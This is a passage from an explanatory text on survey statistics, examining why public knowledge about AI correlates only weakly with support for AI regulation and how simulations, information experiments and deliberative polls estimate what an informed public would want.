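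With the 14,239 people in the seven-country AI survey, the margin of error is only about 0.016, so a correlation of 0.05 would clearly differ from zero, but it would still be weak. These margins assume a simple random sample, and weighting the respondents usually widens them.

A result that isn't statistically significant can still be weak evidence of a link. In the seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg found a significant preference for safety over innovation in six countries. In China the estimate also favoured safety, but *p* was 0.072, meaning that if there were no preference, chance would produce a result at least this large about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence that Chinese respondents prefer safety, and it would be wrong to report it as evidence that they have no preference.

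An analyst who wants to claim that there is no meaningful link needs an equivalence test. The analyst first decides which correlations would be too small to matter, say anything between −0.10 and 0.10, and then checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside those limits. This is equivalent to running two one-sided tests at 5% each. With 1,000 respondents and a correlation of 0.05, the interval runs from −0.002 to 0.102, which narrowly crosses the upper limit, so the analyst can't make the claim. With 14,239 respondents and the same correlation, it runs from 0.036 to 0.064, so the analyst can say both that a link exists and that it is too small to matter. The limits have to be set before anyone sees the result, because otherwise they could be chosen to fit it.

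### Error and lack of variation

Random measurement error shrinks correlations. If the quiz has a reliability of 0.22, like three typical questions from the AICOS test, and the attitude measure has a reliability of 0.70, the attenuation formula turns an observed correlation of 0.05 into an estimated true correlation of about 0.13. With 1,000 respondents, the confidence interval around that estimate runs from −0.03 to 0.29, so the survey provides very little information about how knowledge and support are related.

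Poor measures also make an equivalence test too easy to pass. With these reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as about 0.08, which is within the limits of ±0.10. To rule out true correlations beyond ±0.10, the analyst would need limits of about ±0.04 on the observed correlation. That takes nearly 1,800 respondents, even if the observed correlation is exactly zero.

A correlation can also be small because most respondents hold the same view or get the same quiz result. Suppose 90% of respondents support the law and only 5% pass the quiz. Even if everyone who passes supports the law, the correlation between passing and supporting can't exceed 0.08. A correlation of just 0.05 would then mean that about 3% of those who pass oppose the law, compared with 10% of those who fail, which is a threefold difference.

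The German survey in which 90% wanted legal requirements for AI is close to this situation. A pollster can get more variation by asking about trade-offs. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to rate proposals one at a time, even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of the scale. People showed clearer preferences when asked to choose between two proposals.

### A curved relation

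Correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so it can miss a strong but curved relation. Suppose equal numbers of people score 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a quiz, and their average support for the law is 4.6, 5.3, 5.3 and 4.6 on a seven-point scale. This pattern could arise if people learn about the harms of AI first and the costs of regulating it later. The correlation is zero, but if support has a standard deviation of 1.5 among people with the same score, quiz scores explain about 5% of the variance in support, as much as a straight-line correlation of 0.23 would.

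A chart of the four averages would show this. It may also show that only people who scored zero differ from the rest, which could be a sign of careless responding. On a longer quiz, an analyst can add the square of the score to the regression or draw a smoothed curve through the data.

### Opposite links that cancel

Suppose half the respondents belong to each of two parties, and quiz scores correlate with support at +0.3 in one party and −0.3 in the other. If the parties have the same average score and the same average support, the overall correlation is zero. If one party averages 0.4 standard deviations higher on the quiz and 0.5 higher in support, the overall correlation is 0.05.

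An analyst can detect this by calculating the correlation in each party and testing the difference. With 500 people in each party, the margin of error for the difference is about 0.12, twice the margin for the whole sample. A survey of this size would easily detect a correlation of +0.3 in one party and −0.3 in the other, but would usually miss a difference of 0.1.

The best-known example concerns climate change. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 Americans to rate the risk it poses from 0 to 10 and to answer eight science questions and 14 mathematical problems. The correlation between science scores and perceived risk was only −0.05.

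The researchers also used two scales to ask whether people prefer social hierarchy to equality and individual freedom to collective action. People in the top half on both scales, whom the researchers called hierarchical individualists, rated the risk at 3.2 on average. Those in the bottom half on both, the egalitarian communitarians, rated it at 7.4. The combined science and mathematics score correlated with perceived risk at −0.12 among hierarchical individualists and +0.08 among egalitarian communitarians.

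These correlations point in opposite directions, but both are weak. Adding values to the regression raised the variance explained from 1% to 30%, and then letting the association with knowledge vary with people's values raised it only to 31%. The published coefficients imply a very large gap between people with strongly opposed values even among those with low knowledge scores, about 4.7 points, and a gap about a fifth wider, 5.6 points, among those with high scores.

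On nuclear power, high scorers were less worried than low scorers in both groups, but the difference was greater among hierarchical individualists, so the gap between the groups widened with higher scores here too. The associations in the two groups ran in the same direction and did not cancel out. The overall link was strong, with perceived risk about 0.3 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in the combined score.

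Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for the same pattern on six topics in a large American survey from 2006 and 2010. They measured education in three ways: general schooling, science courses and a science test scored from 0 to 11. For each measure and topic, they tested whether the gaps between liberals and conservatives and between religious liberals and fundamentalists widened with education. Of the 36 tests, 16 were significant at the 1% level, and all 16 showed wider gaps among people with more education or knowledge.

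Those results were all on stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change. On stem cells, for example, the political gap among people who scored five points above average on the science test was about twice the average gap. There were no such results for nanotechnology or genetically modified food, which were controversial but had not become part of the same political and religious conflicts. The climate result is less secure than the others because it comes from only 141 people.

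### Why gaps might widen with knowledge

Kahan and colleagues attribute this pattern to motivated reasoning. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it can affect friendships and careers. An oil worker in Oklahoma City who worries about warming might lose colleagues' respect, and so might an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. People therefore have an incentive to agree with their group, and those who reason well are better at finding evidence for its view and explaining away evidence against it. The researchers called this their best provisional understanding and asked for experiments to test it.

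Drummond and Fischhoff suggest two other possibilities, neither of which requires anyone to distort the evidence. Educated people may be more confident in their opinions than their knowledge justifies, or they may be more likely to know which side their party or church has taken.

Different prior beliefs could also produce the pattern. Someone who has heard for years, from sources they trust, that warming is natural may reasonably suspect that an article saying otherwise is unreliable. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) tested this by giving people arguments for and against human-caused warming. Some had to answer within 28 seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, which left them little capacity to think. Those who could think freely judged the arguments more in line with their prior beliefs about the climate. Once the researchers accounted for those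 beliefs, thinking didn't increase the effect of party.

This counts against the idea that people reason to protect their party's position, but it doesn't fully refute it, because a person's party may have shaped their prior beliefs. Party and prior beliefs are still distinct enough to separate, since a poll that Bago and colleagues cite found that 53% of conservative Republicans thought human activity contributed to warming.

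Experiments on how people read data have mostly not supported motivated reasoning of this kind. Kahan and others had reported that people who are good with numbers lose their advantage when the correct answer goes against their politics. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test with 2,355 Americans. Each participant saw a table of results about a policy such as gun control and had to work out whether the policy had increased or reduced a problem.

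People were 9 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, so there was some bias. But numerical skill helped almost equally whether or not the answer suited them, with coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110. The uncertainty around the difference was about 0.04 either way, which rules out a complete loss of the 0.11 advantage, by the same logic as an equivalence test. Stagnaro and colleagues list ten earlier replications, of which one succeeded, three had mixed results and six failed. One of the failures was *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), in which 1,114 Democrats and Republicans read data about masks, vaccines and lockdowns about equally well.

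Opinion surveys have provided more support for the original finding. According to the science news site PsyPost, researchers who surveyed 1,267 Americans five times in early 2020 found that political divisions over COVID-19 were stronger among people with higher cognitive ability. The two kinds of result are compatible, because able people can hold diverging opinions even if they all read a table of numbers correctly.

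*Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, by Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres, helps show how often knowledge pushes the parties in opposite directions. It examined 17 disputed topics in two American samples, using tests of reasoning and openness to evidence. On global warming, better reasoning was correlated with accepting the science among Democrats (0.30 and 0.40), but the correlations among Republicans were near zero in one sample and negative in the other (−0.04 and −0.16).

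Across all topics, parties and samples, 40 of 68 correlations were positive, 22 were not significant and 6 were negative. Significant correlations in opposite directions appeared for only three topics, all in the second sample: global warming, evolution and the Big Bang. More often, reasoning ability mattered in one party and not the other. An analyst should therefore check for groups whose correlations cancel out, but shouldn't assume that this explains every weak correlation.

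### Is this happening with AI?

Published tests of whether the link between AI knowledge and policy attitudes differs by party are hard to find. Polls show that Democrats and Republicans have held similar views on AI. In the October 2025 survey by Eom and colleagues, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society. In a poll by Navigator Research, 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans wanted more regulation.

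Similar averages in the two parties don't rule out opposite associations that cancel out, since the parties in the invented example also had the same averages. But among the topics Drummond and Fischhoff studied, more knowledge was associated with wider gaps only where identity had already divided people. If AI follows that pattern, knowledge and attitudes were unlikely to be linked in opposite directions in the two parties in 2025.

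The relationship between party and attitudes toward AI may be changing. According to Tech Brew (2025), Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI in 2021 and 2023, but this gap had closed by 2025. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI.

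If well-informed people are the first to learn which side their party has taken, their views should split by party before other voters' views do. Pollsters could look for this by reporting the link between quiz scores and policy support within each party every year.

Effects can also cancel within one person. Suppose learning about AI makes people see both more risk and more benefit in it, and the added risk they see raises support for a law as much as the added benefit lowers it. The total effect on support is then zero in every party, so splitting the sample by party won't reveal the two opposing effects. To detect them, the analyst has to measure perceived risks and benefits separately.

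### Confounders and unsuitable controls

Education can hide an association as well as create one. Suppose education correlates with quiz scores at 0.45, and quiz scores correlate with support for the law at 0.05. If education correlates with support at +0.10, controlling for it reduces the standardised coefficient for knowledge to 0.01. If education correlates with support at −0.20, the coefficient is 0.18. Among people with the same schooling, those who know more then tend to support the law more, but the raw correlation is small because more educated people tend to support it less.

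Adding controls doesn't always improve the estimate. Suppose learning about AI makes people see it as riskier, and that this accounts for 0.04 of the 0.05. Controlling for perceived risk then leaves only 0.01, so knowledge appears not to matter even though most of its effect works through perceived risk. Lundgren and Tallberg controlled for perceived risk and trust in technology companies, so their knowledge coefficient leaves out any effect that works through either.

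A sensible rule is to control for things that probably came before the knowledge, such as age and schooling, and to show separately how the association changes when attitudes to AI are added. It is often unclear whether the attitudes or the knowledge came first. Worry about AI may lead people to read about it, in which case perceived risk is partly a confounder and the analyst should control for it. Bago and colleagues' control for prior beliefs raises the same difficulty, since a belief can be both a cause and a result of supporting a party. One survey can't show which came first, but interviewing the same people repeatedly can help.

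### Values, trust and interests

People sometimes agree on the facts and still want different laws. A novelist and the founder of an AI company may both know exactly how language models are trained on books but disagree about whether the company should have to pay. If either of them learned more about training, their interests would still conflict.

Support for funding AI research, for example, varies widely with people's broad attitudes to science. Eom and colleagues grouped people by how far they trust science, accept scientists' role in public decisions and expect science to benefit society. In the lowest group, 32% supported federal funding, compared with 62% in the highest. Support differed by only about 10 points between Democrats and Republicans. Perceived risk varied much less across the groups, from 44% to 53%, and the middle group was the least worried.

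Such comparisons can exaggerate how much values explain, because the questions overlap. Someone who expects science to benefit society has already given a reason to fund it. Kahan and colleagues included among their questions about individual freedom whether "the government interferes far too much in our everyday lives". Using that answer to explain opposition to an AI law comes close to using an attitude to explain itself. Researchers could check this better with questions that don't mention government or technology, or by asking people directly why they support or oppose the law.

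In the German survey, Cremaschi and colleagues found that people's views on whether current regulation was adequate were among the strongest predictors of support for legal requirements. Those views depend both on how much protection people want, which is a matter of values, and on what they think the rules already do. A quiz on how AI works would not measure their knowledge of the rules.

### Mixed results across several policies

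Suppose the analyst now asks about 20 policies and finds that quiz scores are significantly related to support for two of them at the 5% level. Even if knowledge were unrelated to all 20, chance would produce one significant result on average. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Answers about different policies are usually correlated, which lowers that probability but makes false positives more likely to occur together.

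The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 policies and 1,000 respondents, a correlation would have to reach about 0.10 instead of 0.06 to count as significant. A true correlation of 0.05 would then pass only about 7% of the time, down from 35%. Drummond and Fischhoff made a milder adjustment by discussing only results significant at 1%. Chance alone would have produced fewer than one such result on average in their 36 tests, so it is very unlikely to explain the 16 they found, even though the tests overlapped.

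A list of the policies with significant correlations can also mislead by separating results that are nearly the same. In a sample of 1,000, a correlation of 0.07 is significant and one of 0.05 is not. The analyst should report all 20 correlations with their margins of error and test directly whether they differ from one another.

Some associations will differ between policies for good reasons. Someone who knows that the United States has no general privacy law has a reason to support one, but that fact has no bearing on whether to subsidise data centres. Knowing how much electricity data centres use might reduce support for the subsidy without affecting views on privacy. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents preferred safety to innovation about equally strongly for AI in policing, warfare and the workplace. But they preferred government rules to company rules for policing and warfare, and had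 no clear preference for the workplace.

Adding all the policies into one "support for regulation" score would hide such differences. The 17 science beliefs that Pennycook and colleagues measured had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.51 in one sample and 0.43 in the other, which implies an average correlation of about 0.05 between pairs of beliefs. People who accepted the science on one topic were hardly more likely to accept it on another.

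Researchers can best avoid reading too much into a mixed pattern by writing down, before the survey, which fact should affect which policy and in which direction. If the correlations come out at +0.15, 0 and −0.15 as predicted, they are good evidence that knowledge matters, even though their average is zero. The same results are much weaker evidence if the researcher comes up with reasons for them only after seeing them.

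### What doesn't follow from a weak association

A weak association doesn't show that the public is ignorant. If every respondent had answered five more questions correctly, the average score would be higher but the correlation would not change. To judge how much people know, a researcher has to look at the scores themselves and at whether the quiz covers facts that matter for the policy.

A weak or mixed association also doesn't show that people's views are arbitrary. Someone may support a law because of firm values, or because of a fact the quiz didn't cover. Arbitrary views would change from one interview to the next, as many did in Converse's study, and would have little connection with a person's other opinions. In the seven-country survey, however, people who saw AI as riskier, less predictable or more likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety over innovation.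 People who favoured international cooperation in general also had a stronger preference for international AI rules.

Information may still change people's attitudes even when quiz scores are only weakly associated with them. The correlation compares people who already know different amounts, and doesn't measure what happens when someone learns something new. For example, a fact that nobody knows can't correlate with anything, but it might change many minds once people hear it. Testing this requires an experiment that gives the fact to some people and not to others.

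## Would people want different policies if they knew more?

Researchers have tried to answer this question by using ordinary survey data to simulate an informed public, by giving facts to a random group of respondents, and by briefing people at length.

### Simulating an informed public

An informed-opinion simulation is a statistical estimate of what people would want if everyone had a high knowledge score. The analyst:

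1. asks people about their policy attitudes and background, such as age, education and party, and measures their knowledge
2. fits a regression that predicts each person's attitude from the knowledge score and the background
3. sets everyone's knowledge score to the maximum, leaves the rest unchanged and predicts each attitude again
4. averages the new predictions and compares the result with actual opinion.

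An invented survey about an AI law shows how this differs from simply reporting what high scorers think:

| Invented respondents | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 50% | 50% |
| High scorers in the group | 20% | 40% |
| Support among low scorers | 50% | 70% |
| Support among high scorers | 70% | 60% |

Actual support is 60%. If every low scorer took on the views of high scorers in the same age group, support would be 70% among younger people and 60% among older people, or 65% overall. This simulated figure is higher than the 63% support among actual high scorers because two-thirds of them are 50 or over, while the simulation keeps each age group at its real size.

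The political scientist Larry Bartels applied this method to American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 in *Uninformed votes* (1996). He measured knowledge by interviewers' ratings of how informed each person seemed, and used the votes of better-informed people with similar characteristics to estimate how each voter would have voted if fully informed. On average, a voter's chance of choosing a given candidate was about 10 percentage points away from the fully informed figure. Bartels also described this result in Wilson Quarterly's *The Irrational Electorate*, writing that actual votes fell about halfway between fully informed votes and coin flips. For example, a voter with a 70% chance of voting Republican if fully informed might have only a 60% chance.

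Many of these errors cancelled out, as they partly do in the invented survey, where younger low scorers move up by 20 points and older ones move down by 10. The remaining errors gave incumbent presidents almost 5 points more than a fully informed electorate would have, and Democrats almost 2 points more, but correcting them would not have changed any winner. Outcomes may be more sensitive to such errors where there are more parties. *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) cites simulations in which the result would probably have been different in one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones.

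Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied the method to policy questions from the American National Election Studies of 1988 and 1992. He argued that surveys misrepresent the mix of views in a society partly because some groups know more than others. In a later book, he found that the simulation moved the average person's chance of giving a particular answer by 12.8 points and overall opinion by 6.5 points. Simulated opinion was less conservative on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on morality and the limits of government.

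These figures depend on which background characteristics the analyst holds constant. Ahlstrom-Vij simulated Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, using 1,467 people from a 2017 survey. Support for remaining in the EU rose 5.1 points, from 49.4% to 54.5%. The increase was 6.3 points when he stopped controlling for party and union membership, and 2.5 points when he kept those controls and added authoritarian attitudes, such as wanting stiffer sentences for criminals. Remain was ahead in all three versions.

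Ahlstrom-Vij argues against controlling for authoritarian attitudes, because people who learn about politics early in life might never develop them. Holding them constant would then remove part of the effect of knowledge. But the attitudes might also come first and discourage people from learning, in which case failing to control for them would overstate the effect.

### The seven-country survey as a simulation

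In Lundgren and Tallberg's AI survey, 77% of respondents were low scorers, and high scorers supported regulation 0.257 points more than they did, after controls. If knowledge caused the whole difference, bringing low scorers up to the knowledge level of high scorers would raise average support by 0.77 × 0.257 ≈ 0.20 points, from 5.28 to 5.48. This estimate is rough, and sampling error alone gives the new average a range of about 5.41 to 5.55.

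That is a small shift in a public that already leans well towards regulation. The estimate is too large if careless responding produced part of the coefficient, though random error in the quiz would have reduced it. The regression also holds perceived risk constant, so the simulation assumes that learning more about AI doesn't change how dangerous people think it is.

A bigger limitation is that the simulated public counts as highly knowledgeable because it can answer the three quiz questions. These data can't show what people would want if they understood how an AI law works.

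### Differences that nobody measured

A simulation assumes that low scorers would think like high scorers of the same age, education and so on. But high scorers may differ in other ways, such as being more curious, having friends who work in technology, or having more to gain from a policy. The philosopher David Estlund raised this objection to treating educated people's views as the informed ones, since unknown biases might come with the education.

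Ahlstrom-Vij defends a radical proposal in which governments would interview voters at length and let their simulated preferences decide elections. To the objection that the model may omit a relevant factor, he replies that analysts should add any factor critics can name. He argues that critics who say only that some unknown factor might exist are demanding certainty, which no existing electoral system can offer either, since low turnout or voter suppression may also distort the result.

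The reply has some force as a defence of the proposal's legitimacy, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. A researcher who wants to know what informed people would think can calculate how strong an unknown factor would have to be to explain the link between knowledge and support, which is better than requiring certainty or relying on trust. In the seven-country survey, that link is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.07. A factor that correlated at 0.27 with both knowledge and support would produce a link of that size by itself (0.27 × 0.27 ≈ 0.07), even after the existing controls. Interest in AI news could easily be that strong. To produce a correlation of 0.40, a factor would have to correlate at about 0.63 with both, and a factor that strong is much harder to overlook.

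Later research strengthens the objection. The political scientist Matthew Levendusky concluded that the effects of general political information "are much smaller than previous estimates suggest", according to the blog post *What People Know isn't as Important as We Thought* (2011).

Jasjeet Sekhon tried to reduce the problem by following the same people over time. In *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, he matched people who became better informed during a campaign with people who started out similar but didn't become better informed. In the United States, the two groups' voting intentions differed in September, but not significantly by November. In Mexico's 2000 election, differences remained on election day. Sekhon thinks American campaigns give poorly informed people enough cues to vote as better-informed people like them do.

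Matching can still miss a change during the campaign, such as a new job that affects both learning and voting. AI policy has had few long campaigns in which parties, unions and newspapers all publicize their positions, so Sekhon's American result may not apply to it.

Sekhon adds that the effect of informing everyone is much harder to predict than the effect of informing one person, because candidates and the media would change their behaviour too. If the public were informed about AI, a company might offer different safeguards and a legislator might write a different bill, but simulations assume that people choose among the policies already on offer.

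### Giving people the facts

Researchers can rule out explanations such as education or curiosity, even if they haven't measured them, by choosing at random who learns a fact. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) told randomly chosen groups of Americans that crime had been falling, or that foreign aid takes less than one cent of every dollar the federal government spends. Compared with people who weren't told, those who heard about crime were less supportive of spending more on prisons, and those who heard about foreign aid were less supportive of cutting it.

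Gilens also found that measures of general political knowledge didn't adequately capture the effect of these facts. Someone may know who controls Congress and still believe that crime is rising. A simulation based on a general quiz therefore can't show what would happen if people learned such facts, and it may show no effect even when one fact would change many minds. The facts had the most influence on people with high general knowledge, perhaps because they could more easily see the implications.

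An experiment on AI by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, published in 2025, comes close to this design. In three online studies, 10,800 people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about immediate harms. Throughout, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

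However, a headline mixes a fact with a point of view, and the main results were about worry rather than support for laws. Seeing AI as a risk and wanting it regulated were only weakly linked in the seven-country survey, so a small increase in worry might barely affect support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg's own experiment doesn't show whether knowing more would change people's policy preferences, because it varied the proposals people chose between and not what they knew about them.

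### Why one fact has a small effect

Even an important fact may barely change average opinion. Suppose that learning the United States has no general privacy law raises support for one by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and a researcher tells a random half of respondents this fact. In Pew's 2023 survey, 23% already knew it, so the average effect can be at most 0.77 × 0.3 ≈ 0.23 points. If a fifth of the respondents don't read the information, the effect drops to about 0.18. With 500 people in each half and a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin of error for the difference between the halves is 0.19, so the researcher would miss the effect about half the time.

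How people react to a fact also depends on what else they know. Someone who learns that no general privacy law exists might react more strongly if they knew what such laws do in other countries or what they cost companies. Respondents may doubt a claim from an unfamiliar survey, or forget it within a week. A small effect in an experiment is therefore weak evidence that years of learning would make little difference.

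The choice of facts can also affect the result. Telling respondents only that there is no general privacy law will probably raise support for one, while telling them only that websites already need a parent's consent to collect data from children under 13 may lower it. Both statements were true in 2023, so an experimenter using either one could report that "informed" people hold a different view. A fairer design would randomly assign respondents to read the first fact, the second, both or neither. The group that reads both comes closest to being informed, although two facts are only a small part of the subject.

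An experiment can also change answers by reminding people of facts they already know. Someone who already knew about the missing law may give it more weight after reading about it. To separate learning from reminding, researchers can ask about the fact beforehand and compare people who knew it with people who didn't. If both groups change equally, most of the effect probably comes from reminding. Researchers have to ask early enough that the question doesn't act as a reminder itself.

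### Briefing people with both sides

A longer briefing gives people more information, including the case against a policy. For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 American adults that summer. Respondents read about what AI can do and what worries people about it, then considered a proposal to require that AI be tested by the government or an approved outside body before companies could put it into general use for major decisions such as hiring and lending.

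Before saying whether they favoured the proposal, respondents rated five arguments for it and five against. One argument for it cited an AI program that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud. The arguments against it included harm to innovation and the danger that officials would build their own biases into the tests. On average, 82% of respondents found an argument for the proposal convincing, compared with 63% for an argument against it. Afterwards, 79% favoured the proposal, including 84% of Republicans, 81% of Democrats and 63% of independents.

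Many people favoured the tests despite seeing merit in the objections. Of all respondents, 79% supported the tests and 69% found the strongest argument against them, about biased officials, convincing. At least 48% must therefore have done both (79 + 69 − 100). They may have weighed the arguments carefully, but some may call every argument convincing.

The result is evidence against the idea that people support AI rules only because they haven't heard the objections, but how strong that evidence is depends on the briefing. Three of the arguments in favour described actual harm caused by AI programs, while the arguments against were mostly general claims about markets and bureaucracy. A sceptic of regulation could reasonably ask for the briefing to include an example of a safety test that delayed a useful product.

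The survey can't show whether the briefing changed anyone's mind or affected the 79% figure, because respondents gave their opinion on the tests only after reading it. They also weren't quizzed on the briefing, so the survey didn't measure what they learned. The researchers could test for an effect by asking a random half of respondents about the proposal before they read the briefing, and could measure learning by giving both halves a short quiz at the end.

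Support was also higher among people with postgraduate degrees (93%) than among those with no more than a high school education (75%). Everyone had read the same briefing, but that does not make people equally informed. Either they took different things from it, or the gap came from differences in income, values and earlier knowledge.

### Learning and changing one's mind

James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which measures opinion before and after discussion. He surveys a representative sample, provides balanced material and usually a weekend of small-group discussion and questions to experts, and then surveys the same people again. Althaus doubts that this makes people fully informed. He thinks that being informed also requires a store of knowledge and habits of thought that help a person make sense of new information, and that these take more than a couple of days to acquire.

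That is a reasonable objection to treating the final answers as the views of a fully informed public. But people who already have these habits acquired them over years in which much else about them also changed, which makes simulations hard to trust. A deliberative poll on AI would have the more modest aim of measuring what ordinary people want after a few days of study.

Even then, learning and opinion change should be reported separately. Suppose participants' average quiz score rises from 40% to 60% and support for an AI law falls from 70% to 62%. What people learned may have lowered their support, or they may have followed a persuasive speaker or gone along with their group. A control group that answers both questionnaires without attending would show how much opinion changed for other reasons, such as the news, but not which part of the event mattered.

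Researchers check whether the people who learned most also changed their views most. Deliberative polls on other subjects have produced mixed results. Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Roger Jowell concluded in 2002 that learning had helped change opinions in a British poll about crime. David Sanders found in 2012 that gains in knowledge explained little of the opinion change in a 2009 poll of people from across the European Union.

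One reason for such disagreement is that measures of change are unreliable, since they contain the random error of both questionnaires. If the spread of scores is the same both times:

reliability of the change = (reliability of the score − correlation between the two scores) / (1 − correlation between the two scores)

If a quiz has a reliability of 0.70 and people's scores before and after correlate at 0.50, the change in scores has a reliability of 0.20/0.50 = 0.40. If the change in opinion is equally unreliable, a true correlation of 0.30 between learning and changing one's mind will appear as about 0.12. With 300 participants, a poll's margin of error for that correlation is 0.11, so it would detect the correlation slightly more than half the time.

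People who already knew the most have little left to learn. What participants learn can also move some towards supporting an AI law and others away from it, so that the changes cancel out. Researchers can detect this by asking about each fact separately and checking whether the people who learned it changed their views in the expected direction.
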